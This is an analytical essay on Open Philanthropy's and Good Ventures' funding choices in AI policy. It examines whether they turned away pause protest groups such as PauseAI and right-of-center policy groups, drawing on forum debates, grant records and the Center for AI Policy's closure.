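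A critic in another discussion drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. The critic wrote that a universal and effective ban would be great, but that any specific version seemed likely to tilt the balance of power without achieving the goal. The critic added that anti-nuclear activists had made global warming worse by holding back nuclear power. A supporter of pause groups replied that the world's nuclear stockpile had fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak, then conceded that the collapse of the Soviet Union probably explained more of the fall. The history is too complicated to settle the argument, but the critic's worry that a partly successful campaign might do harm is the same sign uncertainty that Muehlhauser described in 2020.

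One skeptic argued that PauseAI's plan would help only if alignment is hard and the world also gets a "warning shot," an accident bad enough to make governments act but not bad enough to be a catastrophe. The skeptic thought this combination unlikely but still judged PauseAI's work positive in expectation.

Dickens's evidence that a pause would be popular came from the AI Policy Institute, which polls American voters about AI risks. In one of its surveys, 56 percent agreed that it would be good if AI progress slowed significantly, and 27 percent disagreed. In another, 2.5 times as many voters supported SB 1047 as opposed it. Both results concern something milder than a pause, so a voter could favor slower progress and SB 1047 but still oppose a treaty that halted training. Dickens's summary of the first survey mentions slower progress but no cost to the respondent, and SB 1047 would have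 regulated developers without stopping them. Elmore put support for a pause at 70 to 80 percent once someone explains it, but she cited no survey.

One commenter accepted that "pausing AI" was more popular than PauseAI, but doubted that anyone could create a more popular version of the group that actually did anything, because each choice of demands and tactics would put some supporters off. For example, if 60 people out of 100 like the idea of a pause, but 20 of them would accept only a treaty that includes China and another 20 dislike street protests, then a group that marches for an American law represents only the remaining 20. The supporter replied that this was a reason to have ten or more groups with different goals, all pushing in roughly the same direction.

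Elmore says critics wrongly treat a pause campaign as all or nothing, when changing public opinion also makes weaker safety measures easier to pass. One commenter agreed that a large movement would be a success even without a pause, but asked her for figures on what PauseAI had achieved and what it had cost. Elmore also complained that effective altruists refused to come to protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss them. This is a fair point about turnout, but it does not show that larger protests would change policy. Dickens, who had been skeptical of protests, found the research on their effectiveness somewhat stronger than he expected, but said he did not trust sociology much.

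His last premise was that other donors neglected this work. By his estimate, approximately none of the money spent on AI safety went to public advocacy. That would make an extra dollar go further if the advocacy is useful, but it wouldn't matter to a funder who thinks the advocacy might be harmful. PauseAI US did have other donors, though, and Elmore named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among them.

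Doubts about a pause were common enough in the field that Open Philanthropy's reluctance needs no special explanation. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people working on AI safety often named advocating an unhelpful pause as one of their movement's mistakes. They also often cited ignoring policy as a possible route to safety and supporting the leading AI companies, which they said had led to a race between them. Elmore might have made these last two criticisms herself. The participants reached no consensus, and the sample may not represent the field. Elmore would add that many effective altruists took their cues from Open Philanthropy, in which case their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it looks.

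Connor Leahy and Gabe, who argued for more candor, suspected that many people kept quiet about a pause for tactical reasons. Too many of the researchers, investors and politicians they had talked to said that stopping progress would be great but infeasible. These people therefore argued only for what seemed achievable, fearing that a more extreme position would damage their credibility. In a related debate, one writer wanted every company policy and regulatory proposal to acknowledge that a halt would be ideal, so that officials would know experts believed it. Another participant replied that pressing people to endorse policies they supported only in theory was unlikely to work politically.

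Muehlhauser is a partial exception. In a later post he wrote that people who believe that anyone who builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will kill everyone "should be encouraged to make their arguments loudly and repeatedly," because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he thought public argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. In his view, most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the draft European code of practice for AI developers, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He considered public argument possibly necessary but far from sufficient. That is a reason to support both kinds of work, and it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy put so little into public argument.

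### What a grantmaker said about the campaigners

The most specific public account of how Open Philanthropy's staff viewed these groups comes from Trevor Levin, who joined its AI governance and policy team in June 2023, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Trevor Levin*. That December, as tlevin, he published *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (2023), an overview of the European Union's new AI law.

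A commenter, Akash, replied that Levin had left out the politics. France and Germany, under pressure from the AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had tried to remove rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products run on. Well-known figures had fought back with open letters, opinion pieces and private lobbying. Akash thought Open Philanthropy was "too wary of advocacy, campaigns, lobbying" and that its money and culture had drawn people into research instead. He acknowledged that he had not given compelling evidence for this.

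Levin answered that his employer's strategy was "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy. He said it had taken time to hire people who understood the opportunities, and that the latest hiring round had listed American policy advocacy as a specialty it wanted. He doubted that people researching the European rules or working on them in Brussels should have spent their time on public campaigns. Akash found this too vague and asked him about several groups by name.

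Levin replied in the LessWrong discussion of *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, stressing that his opinions were personal. He said Open Philanthropy had so far funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress and policy analyst Sam Hammond because both explained policy ideas well to important audiences and understood the technical problems. His opinions of the other groups were mixed.

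| Group | What Levin liked | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | The pause letter started a public conversation that helped others talk to European policymakers | The letter caused some controversy, and he knew less about the institute's American work |
| The Future Society, a policy nonprofit | Its discussions with policymakers in Europe | He knew less about its American work |
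| Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for strong rules and later ran out of money | Its thinking about which policies would work, and how quickly it was learning | It had less of a track record |
| Control AI, a campaign group | Its proposal for international control of advanced AI | Its attacks on companies' voluntary safety policies |
| Elmore and PauseAI | Raising awareness of catastrophic risk, and a protest at which activists gave Meta employees a research paper | Activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims, and calling for a pause was "complicated" |

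Levin called a pause complicated because some of the policies that go by that name might be good and others bad, and because a campaign might backfire with the experts policymakers were likely to trust, even though the public seemed to be on board. He also thought a campaign might start a productive discussion about narrower rules. He was more uncertain about PauseAI than hostile to it, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting Anthropic, but he was speaking only for himself and had been in the job for six months.

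Levin said he was excited about more projects than he thought Open Philanthropy should support, because a grant had to meet a higher bar and Open Philanthropy was sometimes the wrong funder. His reply does not show why any particular group went without a grant. The Future of Life Institute may have gone without one because it had an endowment that Dickens put at about $400 million.

He did say he looked for advocates doing the kind of work they are already good at. He would be excited about veterans of Congress meeting staffers, strong writers starting a blog, or people with a record of successful animal advocacy trying similar techniques on AI policy. He said advocates should not use bad arguments to win short-term victories. Where possible, they should avoid making enemies, keep the issue somewhat bipartisan, and not further alienate mainstream machine-learning researchers or people who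 work on bias in AI. He conceded that avoiding further alienation of these two groups would sometimes involve steep tradeoffs.

Levin's standards are reasonable, but a new protest group will struggle to meet them. It has no record, its volunteers are mostly learning as they go, and it has to simplify its message for signs. It also has opponents almost by definition. Open Philanthropy could therefore turn down nearly every such group without a rule against protest. The standards did leave room for confrontation by experienced people, and Open Philanthropy had supported such work in other fields, including the ballot initiative behind California's Proposition 12.

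### "Insufficient" or "safety-washing"?

Levin objected to how Control AI criticized responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which are companies' own written commitments to add safeguards as their AI systems reach set levels of capability. Critics have accused Open Philanthropy of steering talent toward RSPs at the expense of laws. Control AI campaigned against RSPs and called them "counterproductive safety-washing," meaning that they made companies look safer than they were. Levin agreed that RSPs were "insufficient" and thought Control AI should have said that more often instead.

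Calling RSPs insufficient implies that a company with one has done something useful and that the government should require more. Calling them counterproductive implies that the company may be worse than a competitor with no policy, because it has made lawmakers feel that somebody is already handling the problem. Levin feared that the harsher message would discourage companies from writing RSPs, which he considered a very positive step. A company has less reason to adopt one if it expects as much criticism for doing so as for doing nothing.

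Control AI's position makes sense if voluntary policies delay laws. In that case, calling the policies merely insufficient would understate the harm, and discouraging companies from writing them would be the goal. So the dispute depends on whether governments would have acted sooner without the policies, and neither side produced evidence about that.

Dickens came to think that the two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. He dropped a long draft attacking RSPs after finding that their leading supporters did not much like them either. In his summary, they thought a full pause would be better but was not feasible, so an RSP was a reasonable compromise. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how much harm a pause would do. It might come too early, let China continue alone, or create a "hardware overhang," in which chips keep improving during the pause and AI then advances suddenly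 when training resumes.

### Can a grantee attack an AI company?

In his November 2024 post, Dickens wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any organization that works against AI companies. He also noted that it had given $9 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that drafted the original version of SB 1047. That funding is a counterexample, although a weak one if it came before the bill. His accusation makes more sense as a description of the funder's preferences than of a strict rule.

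Dickens's general argument for confrontation was that companies would fight any rules strict enough to prevent a catastrophe, because those rules would cost them money. He argued that safety advocates might lose that fight, but would certainly lose if they let companies choose the rules. Alexander thought Dickens had picked only cases where working from the inside had failed. He argued that much of the progress in history had come from people who gained influence within an institution and then used it, but he did not claim that this was always better and said he was undecided.

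In October 2024, Habryka described how he thought the funder treated criticism of AI companies. Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat, and he believed that relations broke down after the board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had no goodwill left to protect and was "pretty OK" with people criticizing OpenAI, but that criticizing Anthropic was still "slightly risky." He thought Open Philanthropy would accept a grantee who mixed praise with complaints, but would see one who told Anthropic that it was harming the world and should stop as lacking judgment.

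Habryka's account was milder than some later versions. He said Open Philanthropy would mostly not "totally freak out" over criticism of Anthropic, had become more reasonable, and had its worst failures over reputation elsewhere. He warned that he was speculating and was more likely than usual to be wrong. He also had a stake in the question, since his own organization had lost its funding. But he knew many of the people involved, and his distinction between criticizing a company and telling it to stop would explain why PauseAI had more trouble than a think tank that publishes critical reports.

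Muehlhauser responded to such suspicions in late 2024, writing that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also listed staff and grantees who had criticized frontier AI companies. He called the list a "convenience sample," meaning that a colleague had gathered whatever examples were easy to find.

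The list included two journalists from Vox's *Future Perfect* by mistake. After a commenter asked whether one of them, Kelsey Piper, had received money from Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser replied that his colleague had checked again and that Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication. He offered a critical tweet by Matt Reardon, who was a grantee, as a replacement. The commenter also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that at one time avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser defended that entry, saying that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would consider doing so again. The commenter, who had called the list helpful, accepted his answers.

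The examples disprove the claim that no Open Philanthropy grantee dares to criticize an AI company, but they don't show how many grantees stayed silent. If 200 grantees wanted to criticize Anthropic and 180 decided against it because they feared for their grants, the other 20 would still make a sizable list. A list of critics also doesn't show whether any of them later lost funding, or whether they had demanded that a company stop or only that it improve.

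A better test would compare how often Open Philanthropy renewed funding for grantees who criticized companies and for similar grantees who did not. It would have to separate criticism of OpenAI from criticism of Anthropic, since Habryka claimed that the funder treated the two differently. It would also have to include groups that never received a first grant, because a funder that disliked confrontation would mostly turn confrontational groups away at the start. Only Open Philanthropy has the records to do this, and Muehlhauser's list answered a much easier question.

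### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Protest groups pose a risk to their funders that research groups mostly do not, because they are open to nearly anyone. On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Goldman reported that reporters and critics soon turned their attention to PauseAI and Stop AI because he had used both groups' online forums.

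PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," but the group said none of his messages contained an explicit call to violence. At the time of the attack, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She said the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organizing, and that her group vets volunteers and controls its messages closely. She felt that people were smearing her by linking her to the attack.

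Stop AI also condemned it. It said Moreno-Gama had joined its forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes.

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI until Elmore expelled them because they wanted to break the law as civil disobedience. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had already disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been committed to nonviolence.

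A donor to PauseAI would have had no responsibility for any of this. But both outsiders and people who follow the subject closely confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. In the discussion of Elmore's post, one commenter blamed PauseAI for a protester who had interrupted a public event and called a leading effective altruist a murderer, then learned from a friend that the protester was from Stop AI. Elmore replied that Stop AI had practically stolen PauseAI's name. Goldman also reported, in the article on the attack, that the Future of Life Institute was PauseAI's largest funder. Moskovitz complained of this kind of association after the Boudin affair, when people held him responsible for a grantee's unrelated work.

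The attack came almost three years after Open Philanthropy turned Elmore away, so it cannot explain that decision. Levin's reservations in 2023 concerned exaggerated claims and political backlash, not violence. The attack also doesn't show how often such violence happens.

The people Goldman interviewed disagreed about whether campaign groups make violence more likely. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of both groups, said that Elmore never advocates violence but raises the stakes with talk of doom, and that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, an academic who studies anti-technology extremism, said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and thought that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, argued that nonviolent organizing gives people "something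 other than violence to do."

If Lubrano and Sizemore are right, money for peaceful campaigns might reduce the danger. Weiss-Blatt sees a problem that goes well beyond protests, and she also blamed the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for insisting that human extinction is imminent. A donor who refused to fund PauseAI would avoid part of her criticism, but not the part aimed at anyone who pays people to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

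## Did Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures turn away right-of-center policy groups?

Open Philanthropy's staff were fairly open about their doubts over protest groups but denied having a rule against conservatives. Some critics believed there was such a rule and that it came from Moskovitz. The public record supports the narrower charge that Good Ventures declined to fund "some kinds" of right-of-center advocacy on AI. Open Philanthropy had recommended grants, all small by its standards, to several conservative and libertarian groups.

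### Habryka's claim

Habryka made the broadest version of the charge in an October 2024 comment. He wrote that he had pieced together, from various things he had heard, that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work." He labeled the comment partly speculative but was quite confident of the broad trends. He did not name any conservative group whose application Open Philanthropy had refused.

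Habryka thought the reason was Moskovitz's politics, not a conflict of interest. He wrote that Moskovitz was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing. Habryka did not blame the staff. He thought many of them would love to fund more organizations on the right and would hate to see AI become a partisan issue, but that the donor's limits mostly prevented them from acting on this.

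Habryka was most worried about the effect on groups that already had grants. He thought an AI policy organization would avoid working with Republicans if it believed it might lose all its funding for doing so. He said this encouraged polarization "with billions of dollars," though that figure describes the donors' fortune better than their spending on AI policy.

Another user offered the Horizon Fellowship as a counterexample, since Open Philanthropy supports it and it places fellows in the congressional offices of both parties. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work. But he thought Horizon was safe partly because, like Open Philanthropy, it looked professional and made few public statements. If a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited Horizon, he thought there was a decent chance its funding would be in jeopardy. He thought a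 prominent Democrat doing the same would not cause that trouble.

That last comparison is doubtful. When Moskovitz explained how a grantee's politics had hurt him, his example was Chesa Boudin, a progressive prosecutor. He may have been more sensitive to associations with the right, but he clearly disliked some associations with the left too.

### How bipartisan were the "bipartisan" groups?

A second commenter, who was more comfortable than Habryka with funders playing politics, agreed with him on this point. The commenter thought that many of the supposedly bipartisan groups Open Philanthropy funded leaned left, and proposed testing any new bipartisan initiative by asking what percentage of its staff is Republican. Some groups whose staff are 90 percent Democrats do serious work with both parties, the commenter wrote, but others have few Republican contacts and only a cursory understanding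 of what Republicans believe.

Nobody in the discussion applied this simple test to a list of grantees, and the results would be hard to interpret without a comparison. Muehlhauser wrote that most people in AI governance were personally left of center and had more contacts on that side, whether or not his organization funded them. If 85 percent of staff were Democrats both at funded groups and at similar groups without Open Philanthropy's money, its funding choices would not explain the imbalance. A gap between the two would be better evidence that those choices mattered, but still imperfect, because Open Philanthropy had spent years training and recruiting people for the whole field.

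### Asking a language model

When a user asked for examples of right-of-center policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded, someone suggested Civita, a Norwegian think tank that discussed foreign aid with conservative lawmakers. Habryka replied that he had meant American politics, where "right of center" means something completely different. He then asked o1-preview, an OpenAI model, to check a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 for any to right-of-center political think tanks or organizations in the United States, and it found none.

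Another user wanted to know whether the model would find any left-of-center grants either. Habryka asked it, and it listed 11 of the 151 grants, worth about $6.4 million, or 4 percent of the money. He thought this answer was poor and suspected it had missed some left-leaning AI grants.

The list is more useful than he allowed, because it shows what the model counted. Two of the 11 grants went to groups that want to make it easier to build housing. Three were for animal welfare or plant-based food, and the other six were for foreign aid, global health or economic policy in India. The user who asked for the comparison pointed out that pro-housing groups are not very left or right, and that the argument was not really about animal or global health advocacy. Without those subjects, the model's count of left-of-center grants would also be zero. The absence of conservative think tanks is therefore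 weak evidence of bias, since the model found hardly any domestic political groups of any kind.

The check had other weaknesses. The model's latest examples were from June 2024, and Good Ventures made a grant to a right-leaning think tank that July. Either the spreadsheet did not include it or the model missed it. The public database also generally leaves out grants paid by other donors, and Open Philanthropy said it was sending conservative applicants to those donors. Habryka acknowledged that his method was imperfect, and that so little time had passed since Good Ventures changed its approach that he would not expect much counterevidence even if his claim were false. He still believed that no public counterexample existed.

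### What the grant records contain

There were several, although the ones before 2023 had nothing to do with AI.

| Recipient | Subject | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Conservative Union Foundation | Criminal justice | 2016 | $200,000 |
| American Conservative Union Foundation | Criminal justice | 2017 | $206,000 |
| Niskanen Center | Immigration | January 2018 | $400,000 |
| American Conservative Union Foundation | Criminal justice | August 2018 | $212,000 |
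| Niskanen Center | Immigration (exit grant) | January 2020 | $200,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | AI policy | June 2023 | $552,500 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | AI policy (exit grant) | July 2024 | $423,500 |

These seven grants come to about $2.2 million. The list is probably incomplete, and it omits a 2015 grant to the Niskanen Center.

The criminal justice grants are the clearest case of deliberate work with conservatives. Open Philanthropy funded the American Conservative Union Foundation's reform center because its leader, Pat Nolan, could speak to the conservative base, and hoped the grant might increase Republican support for reform. It renewed the grant in 2017 and 2018, according to its own *American Conservative Union Foundation Center for Criminal Justice Reform 2017* and Good Ventures' *American Conservative Union Foundation — Criminal Justice Reform (2018)*.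 These grants were still a small part of the program. InfluenceWatch, a right-leaning watchdog, counts 322 grants worth $128 million to criminal justice reform groups since 2015, and the conservative foundation received less than half a percent of that money. InfluenceWatch credits all the grants to the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which dates only from 2016, so the attribution is doubtful.

The Niskanen Center is a less clear case. Good Ventures' *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy* describes it as a libertarian think tank, but the grant supported its work to reduce barriers to immigration, a goal many Republicans oppose. Someone looking for conservative allies might not count the center as one.

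The Foundation for American Innovation is the most relevant group here because it works on AI. A compilation of tax filings by Grantable lists the Bradley Impact Fund, a conservative donor fund, among its supporters. Sam Hammond, whose AI advocacy Levin said Open Philanthropy had funded, is associated with the foundation, and in 2025 the two launched a conservative fellowship on AI policy, according to an index of *Astral Codex Ten*. Good Ventures' two grants to the foundation totaled $976,000, about twice the $470,000 that Grantable found from three other grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Grantable's list is incomplete, however, because it omits at least Good Ventures.

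The 2023 grant contradicts Habryka's claim as he worded it, because it supported advocacy as well as research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI safety policy advocacy*. But he may have been close to right about where funding was heading. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* shows that the July 2024 payment was an "exit grant," meaning a last payment before the funder leaves. When Habryka made his claim three months later, Good Ventures was ending its support for the one right-leaning AI group in the table.

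The exit came a month after Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several sub-causes, so the two decisions may be connected, but the grant page gives no reason for the exit. Good Ventures had already made an exit grant to the Niskanen Center in 2020, according to *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2020)*, well before the disputes over AI.

The older grants are also a problem for Habryka's explanation. In 2018, according to InfluenceWatch, Moskovitz gave $3 million to MoveOn.org Political Action and $2 million to the Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democrats. That August, Good Ventures paid the American Conservative Union Foundation. Moskovitz's support for Democrats did not make him refuse conservative grantees then, so it cannot be the whole reason he would refuse them in 2024. Something else would have had to change, such as his willingness to answer for grantees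 he knew little about, which he said he no longer had by 2024.

Housing policy is a useful comparison because conservatives and libertarians have their own reasons to loosen zoning rules. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Land Use Reform"* lists ten grants from 2022 to June 2024, totaling about $2.9 million, and none went to a clearly right-leaning group. That may be because most went to state or local housing campaigns, many of them in places run by Democrats. Still, the list suggests that AI was not the only field in which few conservative groups received money.

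Other large foundations that conservatives do not usually count as allies have given more to groups on the right:

- Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* records $1.25 million in 2018 for a think tank that Hewlett itself called "right-of-center." The Hewlett Foundation gave it another $1.25 million in March 2024.
- The Ford Foundation gave $1 million to the American Enterprise Institute, a leading conservative think tank, according to Ford Foundation's *American Enterprise Institute for Public Policy Research* (2025).
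- The Packard Foundation gave $1.7 million over two years to the Foundation for American Innovation itself, according to Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025). The money was for a project on reforming the federal government, not for AI.

Each of these grants is larger than the total Good Ventures gave the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023 and 2024. They show that a donor whose other grants lean left can support conservative institutions without much difficulty, at least on subjects other than AI.

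### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser answered the critics in November 2024, shortly after the election. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risk from AI was not an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the work his team funded in the United States was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He thought AI policy work aimed at conservatives was "especially urgent and neglected," and said his team regularly recommended such work to several funders.

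A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not listed Good Ventures among them and asked whether to infer anything from that. He disclosed only then that Good Ventures had ruled itself out for "some kinds" of this work. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and were "pretty far from" what Habryka had claimed. Another reader asked him which kinds but got no answer in the thread.

He conceded that Good Ventures had a limit that depended on the applicant's politics, which his first post had not implied, and he did not mention a matching limit on left-of-center advocacy. Habryka thought most readers of the first post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no such preference, and he considered this harmful. Habryka was glad the questions had cleared it up.

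Muehlhauser denied that the limit kept good projects from getting money. He wrote that his team had been looking for right-of-center opportunities for years and had found only a few that seemed likely enough to reduce catastrophic risk. He said "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available for such work and invited people to apply. He also said that Good Ventures still directly funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, including Horizon's fellows, and that he expected those grantees to do more of it under a Republican government.

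Habryka did not believe that a shortage of proposals was the main constraint. He thought Muehlhauser had not met most of the people who could do good work on the right, partly because of Open Philanthropy's own earlier choices. He knew of one or two conservative projects that had eventually got funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and thought its involvement had been slightly unhelpful overall. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had looked at these projects and not thought them very good. He considered that a point in his favor, since it meant the team was not lowering its standards for political balance.

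Neither man named a project, so readers cannot judge its quality. A lack of proposals is also hard to interpret. Conservatives who had heard that Open Philanthropy would not fund them had little reason to spend weeks on an application, and even less reason to leave a job to start a group. A funder with a bad reputation on the right would therefore see few good proposals from the right, whether plenty of people could have written them or hardly anyone could. Publishing the number of right-of-center applications and their outcomes would help, but it would not show how many people never applied.

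### How much money came from anyone else?

Muehlhauser was relying on other donors to fill the gap, but Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced and would continue to do so. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own AI governance and policy team.

Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures had supplied more than 90 percent of the funding in 2024. He would count other donors' grants only to the extent that Open Philanthropy had influenced them, because a grant the donor would have made anyway was not evidence of Open Philanthropy's reach. He excluded AI governance, saying he knew much less about it and that the figure there could be substantially lower.

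Muehlhauser did not want to spend more time on the argument but linked to a counterexample. It was probably the Lead Exposure Action Fund, to which Good Ventures gave $20 million over four years, according to Open Philanthropy, since the amounts match Habryka's response. Habryka worked through them as follows:

1. Good Ventures provided about 20 percent of the pool, which left about $20 million a year from other donors.
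2. Open Philanthropy deserved about half the credit for that money, or $10 million a year.
3. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. For other donors to exceed 5 percent of the total, there would have to be about three projects of this size.

Habryka had not seen three such projects and did not think they existed. His arithmetic is right, but he probably left out a lot of money. Kris Yotam's wiki gives a total of over $650 million for 2024. If other donors gave 15 percent of that, the share Berger reported, they gave roughly $100 million, five times what Habryka had counted from the lead fund.

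Whether Habryka would have won his bet depends on how much credit Open Philanthropy deserves for that money. If it deserves all of it, Good Ventures' share was 85 percent and he loses. If it deserves half, as he assumed for the lead fund, Good Ventures' share rises to about 92 percent and he wins. The break-even point is a little over 60 percent. For his central estimate of 95 percent to be right, Open Philanthropy would have to deserve less than a third of the credit, which seems low for grants it found, investigated and recommended.

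However, this settles little about conservative AI groups. Both men thought Good Ventures' share was lower in AI governance, but neither gave a figure. Large outside donations also would not help a conservative applicant if the donors preferred to fund something else, as most of the lead fund's donors presumably would.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other funders he advised were independent and declined most of his team's recommendations, but said that taken together the recommendations often led to funding. Both can be true when a proposal goes to several donors. If Open Philanthropy sends a proposal to five donors who each have a 20 percent chance of accepting it and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 67 percent. But if all five avoid conservative groups for the same reason, the chance could be close to 20 percent. Habryka guessed that most grants that went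 to outside donors failed, though he also said he would not be surprised if 60 percent succeeded. The published information is not enough to choose between these possibilities.

### Would selective funding polarize AI policy?

Habryka's argument about polarization could hold even if Good Ventures funded some conservative groups, but only if grantees were unsure what would lead it to drop them and had a lot to lose. Suppose a think tank gets $1.5 million of its $2 million annual budget from Good Ventures, and another donor offers it $200,000 for a joint project with a Republican-aligned group. If the director thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Good Ventures will respond by dropping the think tank, the expected loss is $150,000 a year, most of what the project would bring in. At 20 percent, the expected loss is greater than the new grant, so the director should refuse. If Good Ventures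 had promised to judge only the projects it pays for, the expected loss would be zero.

So a fuzzy boundary may deter grantees more than a clear one would, though Muehlhauser presented the fuzziness as evidence that the limit was mild. Because the deterrence could happen without anyone at Open Philanthropy saying anything, it is hard to prove or disprove.

There is little direct evidence that grantees avoided Republicans out of fear, and Habryka named none that had. When a user asked him for examples of AI policy grantees that were clearly left of center, he discussed Horizon but gave no examples. Horizon put fellows in Republican offices and kept its funding. This shows that meeting and advising Republicans was safe, at least for a quiet organization with fellows in both parties, but not that a grantee could safely hire mostly Republicans or argue for AI safety in openly conservative terms.

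Good Ventures also had a more sympathetic reason to think it was the wrong funder. A think tank that wants Republican lawmakers to trust it may be better off without money from one of the Democratic Party's larger donors, and anyone can find a list of Moskovitz and Tuna's gifts to progressive groups on InfluenceWatch. Muehlhauser said that some other organizations could achieve more with little or no money from Good Ventures. But he did not give this as the reason for the limit on conservative advocacy, and the Foundation for American Innovation had accepted Good Ventures' money twice.

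The disagreement is partly about what "right of center" means. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, which would spend at least $120 million over three years on housing, scientific research and economic growth, with half the money coming from Good Ventures. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought this resembled traditional center-left philanthropy. Another speculated that the real purpose was to support a political alternative to Donald Trump. A third complained that the people behind the abundance movement came mostly from bipartisan or conservative-leaning think tanks with ties to technology companies. Grantees will have trouble guessing Good Ventures' limits if people who follow these subjects cannot agree whether the program leans left or right.

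### After Republicans won Washington

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, so weak connections to the right became a greater disadvantage. Before that, a group with mostly Democratic contacts could work through the Biden administration. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Republicans now decided which federal bills received a vote. Connections to Democrats still mattered in states such as California and in the Senate, where most bills need votes from both parties.

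How much influence the field lost is unknown, because nobody has compared what happened with what better-connected groups might have achieved. Republican lawmakers did not all oppose regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1, with nearly every Republican in the majority, to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. The vote suggests that Open Philanthropy's critics were right that there were conservatives for AI safety groups to work with, but also that Republicans could reach this position without a large network of grantees persuading them.

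The timing of Good Ventures' limit matters because political relationships take years to build. By Muehlhauser's account, the limit was probably in place before the election, when a funder worried about catastrophic risk had good reason to prepare for either result, as his search for conservative projects implied. Good Ventures did not loosen the limit until October 2025, almost 11 months after the election.

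Even then, its case-by-case approach left a conservative founder about as unsure of the limits as before. Outsiders will also have trouble checking whether the change led to grants, because grants funded by other donors may never appear in the public database.

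## Why did the Center for AI Policy run out of money?

The Center for AI Policy was a Washington group that lobbied Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems. It shut down in mid-2025, two years after it opened, because Open Philanthropy and several other large funders had turned it down. Good Ventures' reluctance about conservative groups does little to explain its failure, since the center met with offices of both parties and rewrote its main bill in 2025 to suit Republicans. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed the field's preference for research over advocacy. Open Philanthropy told him it doubted the center's political skill, and a former employee who had first blamed the funders later gave more weight to the center's own mistakes.

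### What the center proposed and did

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the center in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4), which let it lobby freely. Much of the original team left soon after the first professional hires that winter, and Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, eventually ran it. He recruited people with long experience in Washington, including a former legislative director for a Republican congressman and a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman. The staff averaged about six and reached ten only in January 2025.

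The center's main product was the Responsible AI Act, a draft law first published in April 2024 that would have created a licensing system for the most advanced AI. Developers would have had to get an independent audit for catastrophic risks. A small government office would have checked the audit and could have blocked the AI's release if the audit looked inadequate.

The bill would also have allowed each company to be held liable for all the damage if several companies together caused a catastrophe. Wholesalers would have had to report selling 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter, and the government could have intervened immediately if a system was escaping human control. The April 2025 version relied more on private auditors and less on the bureaucracy, which Green-Lowe thought was friendlier to Republicans.

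Green-Lowe believed this was as strong a law as Congress would discuss. When the center raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, he wrote, staffers responded with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. In 2025 the center also drafted smaller bills on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning for the most advanced models, and submitted 15 proposals for the annual defense and spending bills.

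By its own count, the center held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe said the edits included changes such as strengthening a safety office or protecting its officials' financial independence. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, but that Congress passed very little legislation.

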